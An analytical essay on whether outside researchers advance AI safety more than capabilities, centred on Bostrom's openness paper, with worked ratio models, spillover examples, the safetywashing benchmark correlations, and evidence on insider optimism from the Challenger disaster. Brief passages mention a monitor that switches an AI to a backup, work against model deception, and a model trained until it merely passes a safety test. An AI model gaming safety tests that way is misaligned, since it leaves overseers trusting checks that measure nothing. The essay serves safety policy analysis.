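# Do outside researchers contribute more to AI safety than to AI capabilities?

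## Where the question comes from

Most of the people who could study or improve an AI system do not work for the company that built it. What they can do depends on what the company shares. It can publish its methods, offer the finished model for download, bring a few specialists into its offices, or share nothing. Outsiders who gain access may find flaws and ways to fix them, which makes the system safer. They may also find ways to make it faster, cheaper or more capable. Whether they contribute more to safety or to capabilities affects what a company should publish and whom it should let in.

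An *outside researcher*, or outsider, is someone who works on AI but is not employed by the developer whose systems or methods are in question. Outsiders may still take that developer's money or learn from its staff. An *insider* is an employee of the developer. The labels are relative, so an engineer at Google is an insider to Google's models and an outsider to OpenAI's. *Safety work* is research meant to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and to find or reduce the harm those systems could cause. *Capabilities work* is research meant to make AI systems more able or cheaper to run.

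### Bostrom's paper on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre he directed, had issued an earlier version as a technical report in 2016. The subject was topical because OpenAI had recently launched with openness in its name. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), a short essay from that summer, described a dispute both inside and outside the AI safety community. Some people feared that one company would end up controlling the most powerful systems. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, took this side and argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Others feared what bad actors would do with code that anyone could run.

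Bostrom uses "openness" as shorthand for releasing all relevant source code into the public domain, promptly and continuously, and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. But a developer can be open about some things and closed about others, so he also considers separately how open it is about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities (what the systems can do and how soon they will do more) and goals. Each of these is a matter of degree. Even the most open laboratories of the time fell well short of Bostrom's picture of maximum openness, in which webcams and microphones run all day so that outsiders can listen in on management meetings.

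Krakovna made a coarser distinction, between technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards). She also suggested that a developer could publish the code that specifies a system's objective and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check the objective without getting a working system. The proposal assumes that a developer can give outsiders what they need for safety work without helping them much with capabilities.

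Most of Bostrom's paper concerns the long term and AI systems at or above human level. He judges openness by its effect on two problems. The *control problem* is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The *political problem* is how to get the people and institutions that hold such systems to use them for the common good. The question about outsiders comes up in his discussion of the control problem.

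### The tie

A common argument for openness is that closed projects are riskier than open ones because outside experts cannot work on making secret systems safer. Bostrom replies that secrecy also stops those experts from improving the systems' "effectiveness", his word for what capabilities work aims at, so "at a first glance, it may look like a tie".

Suppose a project needs ten more years to build a dangerously capable system and ten more years to learn how to control it. Opening the project to outside researchers speeds up both kinds of work by a fifth, so both finish in a little over eight years. The outsiders have done a lot of safety work, but safety is no further ahead of capabilities than it was, and the world has lost more than a year and a half in which institutions or international coordination might have improved.

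The argument from secrecy therefore requires a further reason to think that outsiders help safety more than effectiveness. Bostrom tentatively suggests some. People inside a project may fall into groupthink and optimism, which can distort their beliefs about safety more than those about capability, where feedback is plentiful. Safety is also a public good, meaning roughly that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so a developer has less private reason to supply it. Finally, outsiders and their funders may be more altruistic than insiders, whose personal rewards come more from effectiveness.

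Bostrom makes two points elsewhere in the paper that would favour the opposite conclusion. Safety researchers probably share most of their work already, so a general move towards openness would give them less new material than it would give capabilities researchers. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many scattered people, in which case each extra person adds less to it. Bostrom raises both points while discussing whether openness would leave less time to prepare, and he does not return to them when he discusses outside help, but they apply there too. Someone who accepts all his reasons for favouring outsiders could still conclude that openness does more for capabilities.

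### The race between developers

If outside researchers contributed equally to safety and capabilities, that would count against openness, because Bostrom's main worry is that openness makes the race to build the first superintelligent system closer. If every developer has the same algorithms or source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are near the lead.

A small model in the paper's notes shows why secrecy favours large teams and openness gives small ones a chance. Suppose that each researcher finds any given key idea at a rate of *r* per year, and that a working system needs *k* such ideas. Someone who works alone for *y* years finds a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and finds all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a team of *n* people, the chance of finding each idea rises to *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k*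 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. With *ry* = 0.1 and a team of ten, the team is between six and seven times as likely to succeed if one idea is missing, and about 13,000 times as likely if five are missing. Under secrecy every group has to find all five itself, whereas under openness the first four may already be in print, leaving a small team only the last one to find. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the particular numbers.

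When rivals are close behind, the leading developer can't pause, or accept a slower or weaker system for the sake of safety, without risking its lead. Suppose the final part of a control method can only be built once the rest of the system works, and that building and testing it takes six months. A developer with a two-year lead could take that time and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind a rival, possibly a less careful one. Similarly, if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can choose it. The number of rivals also matters, because one reckless competitor can undo everyone else's restraint. If each rival independently had a one-in-ten chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41 per cent with five rivals and 88 per cent with twenty.

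Bostrom weighs the tighter race against what he calls wider engagement. Openness lets external researchers, who may be less biased and care more about safety, work with state-of-the-art systems. He considers this an important benefit for the control problem and the tighter race an important drawback. If outside researchers contribute equally to safety and capabilities, most of the benefit disappears and the drawback remains. Openness would still help governments and the public plan ahead, but for that a developer need only disclose its plans and what its systems can do, not its code and methods. Bostrom ended up favouring partial openness, in which outsiders help with a project's safety work and monitor its plans and goals, while the developer avoids disclosing too much sensitive information.

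He also thought that early openness does little harm, because what a laboratory publishes decades before the critical stage will have spread anyway by the time the race is close. That position was easier to hold in 2017 than it is now that developers themselves are asking for room to slow down. In September 2026 the leaders of frontier AI companies called for pacing the development of the most advanced systems, and according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) the first step was to be outside evaluators working within the companies. The wider debate is still much the same. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2025) describes openness both as a way to get independent oversight from researchers and startups and as a shortcut that saves adversaries years of work and billions of dollars.

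### The outsiders of 2026

The contributors to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), are a convenient sample of outside researchers working on AI risk. Many hold posts at universities such as Oxford, MIT and Stanford. Others work at research organisations such as Epoch AI and Apollo Research, and two of the writers, one of them a lead writer, give their affiliation as "Independent". Part of the secretariat came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also funds outside research. Outside researchers also include fellows, mostly people early in their careers, whom a programme pays to do research for some months under a mentor who may well work for an AI developer.

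Rival firms are also outsiders, but the argument fits them least well. Bostrom writes of "disinterested outsiders", which describes a doctoral student on a public grant much better than an engineer at a competing laboratory. Yet the engineer probably has more computing power, more relevant skill and a stronger motive to turn a published method into a better product. A developer that puts its work in the public domain cannot choose between the two, so the work reaches both the people who might tilt research towards safety and those who make the race closer.

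### How access has changed

In 2017, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest results at conferences and posted them online, sometimes with the code. Bostrom attributed this openness partly to recruitment, since talented researchers want to build a reputation and so prefer employers who let them publish.

Commercial rivalry has since given companies a reason to publish less. Google changed its policy on releasing AI studies in 2023, partly out of concern that its own papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, according to Fox Business (*Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*). By April 2025, Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, the Financial Times reported in a story that Slashdot excerpted (*DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). One researcher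 there could not imagine the company now publishing the transformer papers, which set out the design behind today's language models. Recruitment is still a reason to publish, though. Analysts at Zeki, which tracks the movement of AI talent, told Fortune (2026) that the tighter rules may have made DeepMind less appealing to research-minded staff.

The open literature as a whole has grown. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading AI conferences published 12,026 papers in 2024, up from 1,206 in 2014, when only four of them met. Outsiders now have far more to read than when Bostrom was writing, but less of it comes from people with inside access to the strongest systems.

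Outsiders can also work directly on an *open-weight model*, one whose weights (the numerical parameters it learned in training) anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are released, nobody can recall the copies. Releasing weights is also narrower than openness in Bostrom's sense. Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who release weights withhold the training code and data. Some disclose little else either. In reporting on a comparison of 13 companies, Stanford University (2025) describes DeepSeek and Meta, both major open developers, as quite opaque.

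In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. The estimate is based on benchmark scores and is weak evidence about models that companies keep to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An outsider who studies a public model may therefore be looking for dangers in a system that the developer's own staff have already moved on from.

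Selected outsiders do get closer access, but for years this mostly meant a short look at a nearly finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes evaluations that often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluators who typically have limited access, limited technical information and little time. Even a government can lose access. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK's AI Security Institute might not get to test the two companies' new systems.

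That autumn both companies began to give a few organisations much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other groups in November. METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it illustrates Bostrom's trade-off. The report states its main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

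## What it means to contribute more to safety

METR went into Anthropic to do safety work, and Anthropic judged that some of what it found could help rivals build more capable systems. One project can therefore add to both sides of the comparison. The comparison itself is also ambiguous, because "outsiders contribute more to safety" can mean at least four things:

- The *majority claim*: outsiders do more safety work than capabilities work.
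- The *share claim*: outsiders spend a larger fraction of their effort on safety than insiders do. This fraction is a group's *safety share*.
- The *productivity claim*: measured against an insider's hour, an outsider's hour is worth more in safety than in capabilities.
- The *ratio claim*: when outsiders take part, safety progress rises relative to capabilities progress. This effect is a *tilt towards safety*.

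Bostrom needs the ratio claim to break his tie. The claim concerns differential technological development, the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that make it safer. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

Bostrom's reasons for favouring outsiders support different claims on this list. The share claim is supported if safety is a public good and outsiders are more altruistic. The productivity claim is supported if insiders suffer from groupthink and optimism, since an outside view helps most where insiders' judgement is most distorted. None of his reasons requires the majority claim to be true, and the ratio claim can be true even if nearly all outsiders work on capabilities.

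### When outsiders raise the ratio

Let *s_i* be the insiders' safety share and *s_o* the outsiders'. Let *m_s* be an outsider's productivity in safety work as a multiple of an insider's, and *m_c* the same multiple for capabilities work. For each unit of capabilities progress, insiders produce *s_i*/(1 − *s_i*) units of safety progress. A new group raises the overall ratio when its own ratio is higher than the existing one, much as a new player raises a team's average height only by being taller than the average. Outsiders therefore tilt the field towards safety when

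*m_s* · *s_o* / (*m_c* · (1 − *s_o*)) > *s_i* / (1 − *s_i*).

The number of outsiders does not appear in the condition. It affects how far the ratio moves, but not in which direction.

Suppose that 1,000 insiders work on AI, 10 per cent of them on safety and the rest on capabilities. Then 500 equally productive outsiders join them, 20 per cent on safety. The number of people working on safety rises from 100 to 200, and the number working on capabilities rises from 900 to 1,300. Although four in five of the outsiders work on capabilities, the safety share rises from 10 to 13.3 per cent, and the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers rises from 0.111 to 0.154. But the gap between the two groups also grows, from 800 people to 1,100, so someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that safety had fallen further behind.

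The ratio claim can also be true without the share claim. Suppose only 6 per cent of the outsiders work on safety, but each achieves twice as much there as an insider would, while the rest match the insiders in capabilities. The outsiders' ratio is then 2 × 0.06/0.94, or 0.128, which is above the insiders' 0.111. With this productivity advantage, any safety share above 5.3 per cent would be enough.

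Productivity can also count against outsiders, many of whom lack access to the strongest models and the computing power to experiment on them. Outsiders who spend 20 per cent of their effort on safety, twice the insiders' share, would still lower the ratio of safety to capabilities output if their productivity relative to insiders were less than four-ninths as high in safety as in capabilities. Even if they were as productive as insiders in both, their effect would depend on the developer. They would raise the ratio for a developer that spends 10 per cent of its effort on safety and lower it for one that spends 25 per cent.

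The condition assumes that insiders' effort is fixed, although a developer might cut its safety work if outsiders did some of it. It also depends on productivity, which is much harder to observe than shares. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure.

### If safety has to be ready in time

Bostrom expects a larger fraction of effort on safety to improve the chances of a "timely solution" to the control problem. Suppose that a dangerous system is 9,000 person-years of capabilities work away, and a way to control it is 1,200 person-years of safety work away. The insiders alone would build the system in ten years and learn to control it in twelve, two years too late. With the 500 outsiders of whom 20 per cent work on safety, the system would arrive after 6.9 years and the control method after six, about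 eleven months before the system, even though the gap in headcount has grown. If the amount of work left is fixed and any number of people can share it, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is the right measure and the gap between their numbers is irrelevant.

A higher ratio may still be too low. If outsiders have a 6 per cent share and double productivity, the system arrives after 6.6 years and the control method after 7.5. This cuts the delay between the two from two years to eleven months, but the shorter delay doesn't help if the first uncontrolled system does irreversible harm.

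A single deadline is also a simplification. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a model in which a developer deploys AI safely only while its "safety range", the level of capability it can handle safely, is above its "capability frontier", the level it has reached. The safety range has to stay above the frontier at every stage, so a late shift toward safety can't make up for an earlier failure. The economist Li Gan reaches a related conclusion in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which treats safety knowledge as a stock that lowers every later risk, so knowledge gained early protects more of what follows. On this view, outside evaluators' work protects least when they first see a model shortly before its release.

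In both examples, outsiders also make the dangerous system arrive more than three years sooner. *Against racing to AGI* points out one drawback of this speed. If developers replace their systems twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI in their own work. Bostrom mentions another drawback in a note. He thought in 2017 that the safety field was probably growing faster than the capabilities field. If that growth would have happened anyway, slower progress would have let the safety share rise without any help from openness.

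### Work that more people cannot hurry

Counting in person-years assumes that twice as many people finish in half the time. Bostrom's point that safety work may be harder to divide puts this in doubt. He cites *Kathleen Fisher on High-Assurance Systems*, a 2014 interview by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Fisher managed secure-software research at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Muehlhauser gave the example of a system that picks advertisements for a website, which programmers can cobble together from existing code and then see whether it works. But when they must be able to prove a system safe, many design choices depend on earlier ones, so people have to wait for each other's results.

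Fisher agreed. She also said that often only the programmer knows the conditions that make a program correct, so anyone else who verifies the finished code has to rediscover them. That would put outsiders at a serious disadvantage in safety work on ordinary software. The analogy with today's AI is weaker, because training sets a neural network's parameters and its developers don't know exactly why it works either. Fisher also described a design that avoids the need to verify an intelligent system. A simple monitor watches the system and switches control to a basic backup if it gets close to unsafe behaviour. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are small enough for current methods.

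Nate Soares, also of MIRI, goes further and rejects the ratio as a guide. In *A note about differential technological development*, he objects to researchers who defend work that advances capabilities by saying that it advances alignment more. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.) In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four strands, each of which takes 25 years however many people join. If artificial general intelligence is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the four strands, even if it completes all 900 of the divisible years.

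Soares thinks that observing how existing systems behave is relatively easy to divide among researchers, while building a theory of minds and goals is not. Outsiders with a downloaded model are well placed to observe its behavior. They might therefore greatly raise the ratio of safety work to capabilities work without reducing the time needed for the theoretical work that determines the outcome.

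Some readers of the essay disagreed. One pointed out that capabilities research may also include work that nobody can speed up. If so, adding people to the parts that can be divided among researchers would barely change when new capabilities arrive. Another thought that practical alignment methods, good enough for the next system, might let that system help align its successor. The disagreement is largely about whether safety requires a long stretch of theoretical work that can't be sped up. If it does, openness could make matters worse even if the ratio claim is true; otherwise, the person-year calculation is a reasonable approximation.

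### What further openness releases

Bostrom's other point is that safety researchers already share most of their work. The condition doesn't account for this because it counts only newcomers, and these researchers are in the field before any outsiders join. Suppose that openness also lets the 1,000 insiders learn from other developers, and that they achieve 5 per cent more in safety and 20 per cent more in capabilities as a result. The ratio still rises above its starting value, to 0.139, if the outsiders have a 20 per cent safety share, but it falls below that value, to 0.106, if they have a 6 per cent share.

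Companies now withhold more capabilities research than in 2017, so a return to openness would release more of it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and that in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's capabilities to its size, data and computing power. The article urges companies to resume such disclosures, partly because they would help outsiders work on alignment and security. The disclosures probably would help with that work, but a training recipe is at least as useful to a competitor.

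Safety work that depends on unreleased models is also less open than Bostrom assumed. His point is weaker for this work, because outsiders would learn a good deal from findings that companies now keep private.

### Work that belongs on both sides

All these ratios depend on being able to tell safety work from capabilities work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) separates them by what researchers have to demonstrate. Mainstream AI researchers show what a system can do, usually on average, whereas alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make it do, even in the worst case. A safety researcher therefore learns more from the 0.1 per cent of cases that a system fails than from the 99.9 per cent that it passes.

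That distinguishes the aims well enough, but the results can serve both. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives two ways in which safety work can advance capabilities. A system's safety and capability may rise together, or someone may reuse a safety technique to make a system fit for deployment. Such side effects, in either direction, are called *spillovers*.

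Training from human feedback is the standard example of safety work that also improved capabilities. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Safety researchers wanted a way to convey goals that nobody can write down as a formula. The method also helped turn programs that continue a text into assistants that follow instructions, which could be sold as products. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a personal web page on the overlap between the two fields, calls it the most prominent case of alignment work that improves capabilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax* also uses it as an early example. An alignment tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safe, and a negative tax is a gain. Although the purpose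 of the work on human feedback was safety, much of it counts as capabilities work when classified by its effect.

In 2023, researchers at Stanford University, outside the large developers, published a simpler version called direct preference optimisation. It drops the second model and adjusts the language model directly, making it more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. This made preference training cheaper for everyone, including people with an open-weight model and a modest budget. The procedure is the same whether the preferred answer is the more harmless one, the more useful one or the one that complies with a dangerous request. The method is clearly an outside contribution, but it is hard to say whether it contributed more to safety or to capabilities.

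The spillover from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is more speculative. If researchers found a general search procedure inside a network, they could use it to check what the network was optimizing for, and developers could try to strengthen the procedure. One reader who replied to Soares doubted that such research would change the timing much, because they thought progress comes mostly from building larger systems.

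Evaluations more obviously serve capabilities as well as safety. A test of hacking skill can warn that a model is dangerous, but it also gives developers a score to improve. Research on forecasting capabilities raises a similar worry. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about priorities for research on AI reliability and security. One respondent feared that work on predicting new capabilities would enable advances that offset its safety benefits.

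### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to settle such cases by measurement. They gave each of several dozen language models a capabilities score based on twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score is the first principal component of the results, the single weighted combination that captures the most variation between models. For the 26 chat models, it captured 71 per cent of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100 per cent means identical rankings, and −100 per cent means reversed ones.

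| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Oversight of systems that know more than people | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Even treatment of social groups | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% |
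| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models did worse on flattery and weapons knowledge, so nobody could expect larger models to solve those problems.

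These correlations compare models rather than research projects. A high correlation suggests that capabilities work also improves the safety score, but it doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable, which would weaken the case for outsiders. How well a benchmark measures safety also depends on how researchers use it. Across chat models, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy itself. But it may still isolate calibration well when researchers compare two techniques on a single model.

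The figures also describe models from one period, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Ren and colleagues think some older robustness tests once measured something distinct from capability but no longer do, and they recommend checking the correlations again as training methods change. They did not cover interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

Their explanation of how mislabelling arises matters more for the question about outsiders. Work by a company's safety team tends to count as safety work whatever it contains, and companies like the publicity. Researchers who apply for grants have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work if the funder wants safety work. Company labels may therefore inflate the insiders' safety share, and grant applications may inflate the outsiders'. In the example with 500 outsiders, if half of their 20 per cent were really capabilities work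 and all of the insiders' 10 per cent were genuine, both groups would have a safety share of 10 per cent.

A better test is to hold the model fixed and see whether a technique improves safety but not capability. Anthropic reported such a test on its Alignment Science Blog in August 2026. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, and found methods that improved scores on safety benchmarks while preserving capability. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is good evidence that the methods themselves favour safety, though other researchers could still use the underlying ideas in capabilities work.

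### How much spillovers matter

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for slowing AI development. It considers a rule under which companies would spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent on capabilities directly, which would double the effective capabilities effort. Although this figure is assumed rather than measured, it shows how much a modest spillover can matter when companies do much more safety work than capabilities work.

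At present proportions the effect is much smaller. If every unit of safety work yields a fifth of a unit of capabilities progress, as the proposal assumes, the 500 outsiders with a 20 per cent safety share raise the ratio from 0.109 to 0.149, instead of from 0.111 to 0.154. A spillover that is the same for everyone makes this increase smaller but does not reverse it. It also makes the dangerous system arrive sooner, in this case by about two and a half months. Outsiders would compare less well if their safety work contributed more to capabilities than insiders' safety work did. That is plausible, because outsiders usually publish results that every developer can use, although publication spreads the safety benefits just as widely.

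The AI Futures Project would nevertheless require companies to publish the safety research done under its rule. It expects most research to mix safety with capabilities and doubts that a regulator could separate them. A company that used its safety allowance for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities, and would rise only if the published work was mostly about safety.

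## Are insiders too optimistic about safety?

Bostrom's argument from bias supports the productivity claim, because it concerns how well people judge safety, whatever share of their time they give to it. Bostrom makes the argument in a few conditional sentences. Spelled out, it has four premises:

- Developers are prone to optimism and groupthink about their own projects.
- They get more objective feedback about capabilities than about safety, so the bias distorts their judgement of safety more.
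- Outsiders do not share the bias.
- Correcting the bias leads to progress on safety.

An *optimism bias* is a systematic tendency to judge one's own project safer or more promising than the evidence warrants. *Groupthink* occurs when members of a close group stop questioning one another's assumptions. If a developer were equally optimistic about everything, outsiders might improve its capabilities research as much as its safety work. The argument that outsiders contribute more to safety therefore depends heavily on the difference in feedback between the two kinds of work.

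### Predicting one's own work

Much of the psychological evidence for optimism concerns deadlines. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses, which were nearly finished. On average the students expected to take 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third met their own prediction. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished by that date.

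In a later experiment, students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment, and three observers then predicted when each student would finish. The observers knew the deadline and the student's own prediction. Some also saw the student's plans, some saw how long similar work had taken the student before, and some saw both. The students predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5.

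So the observers were too pessimistic by slightly more than the students were too optimistic, though the typical size of the error did not differ significantly between the groups. Almost half of the observers mentioned the student's past record when explaining their prediction, compared with 2 per cent of the students.

Students working alone are in a very different situation from staff at an AI company. But *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, lists studies that found it in many kinds of personal and professional work. Buehler and colleagues also cite a study in which power station engineers, judging as a group, consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls would take. They add that groups often make more extreme judgements than individuals do.

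All of this supports the claim that people are too optimistic about their own projects. It is weaker evidence that AI researchers are too optimistic about safety. A researcher who is too confident of finishing a model on time is optimistic about capabilities, and can still fear the result.

### What feedback can teach

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough chance to learn them. The two researchers agreed on this even though Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails and Klein showing how well it can work. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Specialists who make long-range political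 forecasts do not meet them, and they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Capabilities work mostly meets the conditions. A researcher who changes a training method can test the new model on a set of problems and soon see whether it does better. Some safety work does too, since a company hears quickly when users talk its chatbot into breaking the rules. But nobody can practise on the failures that worry Bostrom most, which may happen only once, and only in systems more capable than today's. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals can be expert in one part of their job and not in another. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. A safety team might similarly be good at predicting how often a model will refuse a request and poor at judging whether it is deceiving them.

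Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease and confirmed his predictions. A developer that trains a model until it passes a safety test risks a milder version of this mistake, because the model may have learned only to pass the test.

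The premise about poor feedback is therefore plausible for rare and catastrophic failures, but much less so for everyday ones. However, poor feedback explains only why a mistaken belief survives, not why it would be optimistic. Outsiders also have no better feedback about catastrophes that haven't happened. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, which applies to critics as much as to engineers.

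### The risk of losing a Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the report of the presidential commission on which he sat, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

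A simple division between insiders and outsiders does not predict this gap, because both groups were insiders. Feynman also collected estimates for the main engines alone:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
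| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The independent engineer gave the highest figure, as Bostrom would expect, but the Marshall engineers' figure was much closer to that one than to their managers'. The highest figure also may not have been the most accurate. The Shuttle flew 135 times and never lost a crew to its main engines. If the engines had destroyed an average of one flight in 100, the chance of such a record would have been about one in four. At two flights in 100, it would have been about one in 15. The record fits the Marshall figure better, though the comparison is rough because NASA improved the engines over the years.

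The managers had feedback about the risk. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials objected that those rockets were unmanned and that a manned vehicle must be far more reliable. They also misread the warnings from the Shuttle itself. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, although the design allowed for no erosion. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three.

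Later analysis suggests that the engineers were too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculated the danger of early missions with a risk model that drew on thirty years of flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the result for the first flight, a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. The engineers' figure was about an eighth of that. The safety officer's crude count comes very close, since the Shuttle had two boosters and 2 in 25 is about 1 in 12. The match is partly luck, because the later figure includes dangers unrelated to the boosters.

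Hamlin also found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, ending with *Challenger*'s last. It fell substantially only after accidents had exposed its main causes. This is good evidence for Bostrom's point about feedback, because NASA had learned very little from two dozen successful launches about what was most likely to kill a crew.

It is less clear that outsiders would have known better. Benjamin and colleagues list two early risk assessments. One put the chance of losing a crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the other put it at 1 in 35, which was much closer but still too low. They find a similar error in nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation, and the actual rate has been about one in 5,000. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, led that study for the US government, so the reactor builders'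 faith in their own product cannot fully explain the error. Two of the three meltdowns happened in ways the study had not considered.

NASA's managers may not have believed their own figure. Feynman left open whether they exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "for internal or external consumption". The NASA paper *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* traces the problem to the Moon programme, during which the agency stopped estimating risk because the figures were disturbingly high and might worry the public. If so, part of the gap came from NASA's interests rather than honest optimism.

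### The dispute over flu experiments

Bostrom's own analogy raises the same difficulty. In a note, he compares the situation in AI to a debate over *gain-of-function* research on influenza, in which scientists make a virus spread more easily to study how it spreads. In 2011, two laboratories produced bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets. Bostrom contrasts flu researchers, the group most immediately involved, with epidemiologists, scientists in a neighbouring field who were debating with them whether such work should continue.

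The flu researchers may have been biased. They worked with dangerous viruses every day without causing a pandemic, and could easily have taken this as proof that their precautions were sufficient, much as NASA did with its successful launches. But their grants and careers also depended on the experiments, while most epidemiologists had nothing to lose from a ban. In medicine, many studies have favoured whoever paid for them, so self-interest could have produced the same disagreement without any groupthink. Flu researchers also knew more about laboratory precautions, while epidemiologists knew more about what happens once a virus escapes.

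The views of flu specialists who had nothing to gain from the experiments would help separate these explanations, as would a reliable accident rate to compare with each side's estimates. Even an accurate rate would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides also had to weigh the risk against what researchers might learn from the experiments. The analogy shows that researchers in a neighbouring field can see a danger differently, but not which field was right. Also, the critics' main proposal was to stop the experiments, which may well have been wise but is a different contribution from the safety research that Bostrom hopes outsiders will do.

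### Specialists and generalists

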